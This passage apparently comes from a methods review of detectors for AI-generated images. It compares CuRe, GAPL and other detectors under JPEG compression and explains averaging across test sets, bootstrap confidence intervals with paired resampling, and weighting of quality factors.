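In the retest by Xu and colleagues, CuRe's AUC barely changed with the pairing, which supports its developers' claim of stability. Xu and colleagues propose a competing detector, so they had no reason to favour CuRe. However, they used only one JPEG setting, so the retest does not confirm CuRe's result at QF 30. GAPL fell below chance in its worst pairing, a weakness that a sweep with the same quality factor for both classes cannot reveal.

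CuRe was stable under compression, but it was not the best detector on every dataset. On eight sets with images from recently released generators, its mean AUC was 85.2, behind three other existing detectors, the best of which reached 90.0.

### Averages over generators and confidence intervals

An average score can depend heavily on a few test sets. On uncompressed images, CuRe averaged 92.8% across 20 test sets and GAPL averaged 91.3%. CuRe was ahead on 13 of the sets, and its largest leads, 25.4 and 12.3 points, were on two sets of images collected from online platforms. Without those two sets, GAPL would be ahead by 0.4 points on average.

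If we treat the 20 sets as a sample of all the sources a detector might meet, the 1.5-point lead has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +5, so the uncompressed results do not establish which detector is better. The 15.8-point lead at QF 30 is much harder to explain by the choice of sets, but the paper does not give the compressed results for each set. Those results could matter because, in Zhou and Wang's audit, BigGAN alone produced nearly all of an apparent improvement under JPEG.

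Confidence intervals depend on what the tester treats as random. With 168,000 images, the error from sampling images is only about a tenth of a point, but that figure applies to new images from the same 20 sources. An interval for unfamiliar generators has to be based on the much larger variation between sets. CuRe's balanced accuracy on uncompressed images also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five random seeds, so a lead of half a point could come from the seed.

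Testers usually compute an interval with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, recompute the result, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. When comparing two detectors, they should use the same redrawn images for both each time, because some images are hard for every detector and this shared difficulty cancels out. The same pairing works for comparing one detector at two quality factors.

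Aliyev and Rustamov paired their comparisons in this way. The gap between plain EfficientNet-B0 and the original CAFRL at CRF 40 is 3.66 AUC points, with an interval of 2.0 to 5.4. They estimated that their test could not detect differences below about 0.9 points, so they treated a gap of 0.04 points on uncompressed video as a tie. Xu and colleagues resampled whole test sets instead of images, which is better suited to a claim about unfamiliar sources.

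Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited images based on only 217 scenes, so for their tests of explanation maps they resampled whole scenes, not single images. A test with many frames from the same video, or many fakes made from the same photograph, would also need to resample each group together, because treating similar images as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

### Weighting quality factors by how common they are

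The plain mean of the CuRe sweep gives QF 30 as much weight as QF 90. Since JPEGs found online are usually above QF 70, a mean meant to reflect ordinary use should give more weight to the higher quality factors.

In an invented mixture, 60% of images are near QF 90, 30% near QF 70, 8% near QF 50 and 2% near QF 30. The weighted means are 72.2% for UniFD, 87.3% for GAPL and 92.8% for CuRe. CuRe's lead over GAPL shrinks from 7.6 points to 5.6 because GAPL does worst at the settings with the least weight. The order stays the same because the three curves don't cross.

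Some papers set the weights without discussing them. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* describes a test that saves each image at a random quality factor from 30 to 100. If every whole number in that range is equally likely, 56% of the images have a quality factor below 70, which makes the test harsher than the usual mixture of qualities online. Its advantage over separate averages is that one threshold has to work for all the qualities at once.

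The weight given to each quality factor matters most when the detectors' accuracy curves cross. In the *DailyBench* results, NPR was 11 points more accurate than AIDE at QF 75 and 2 points less accurate at QF 50. AIDE would have the higher average over those two settings only if more than about 85% of the images were at QF 50. Leotta and colleagues found that heavy video compression, at CRF 40, can also reverse the order of detectors. The detector with the best average over mild and heavy settings may therefore not be the best at either.
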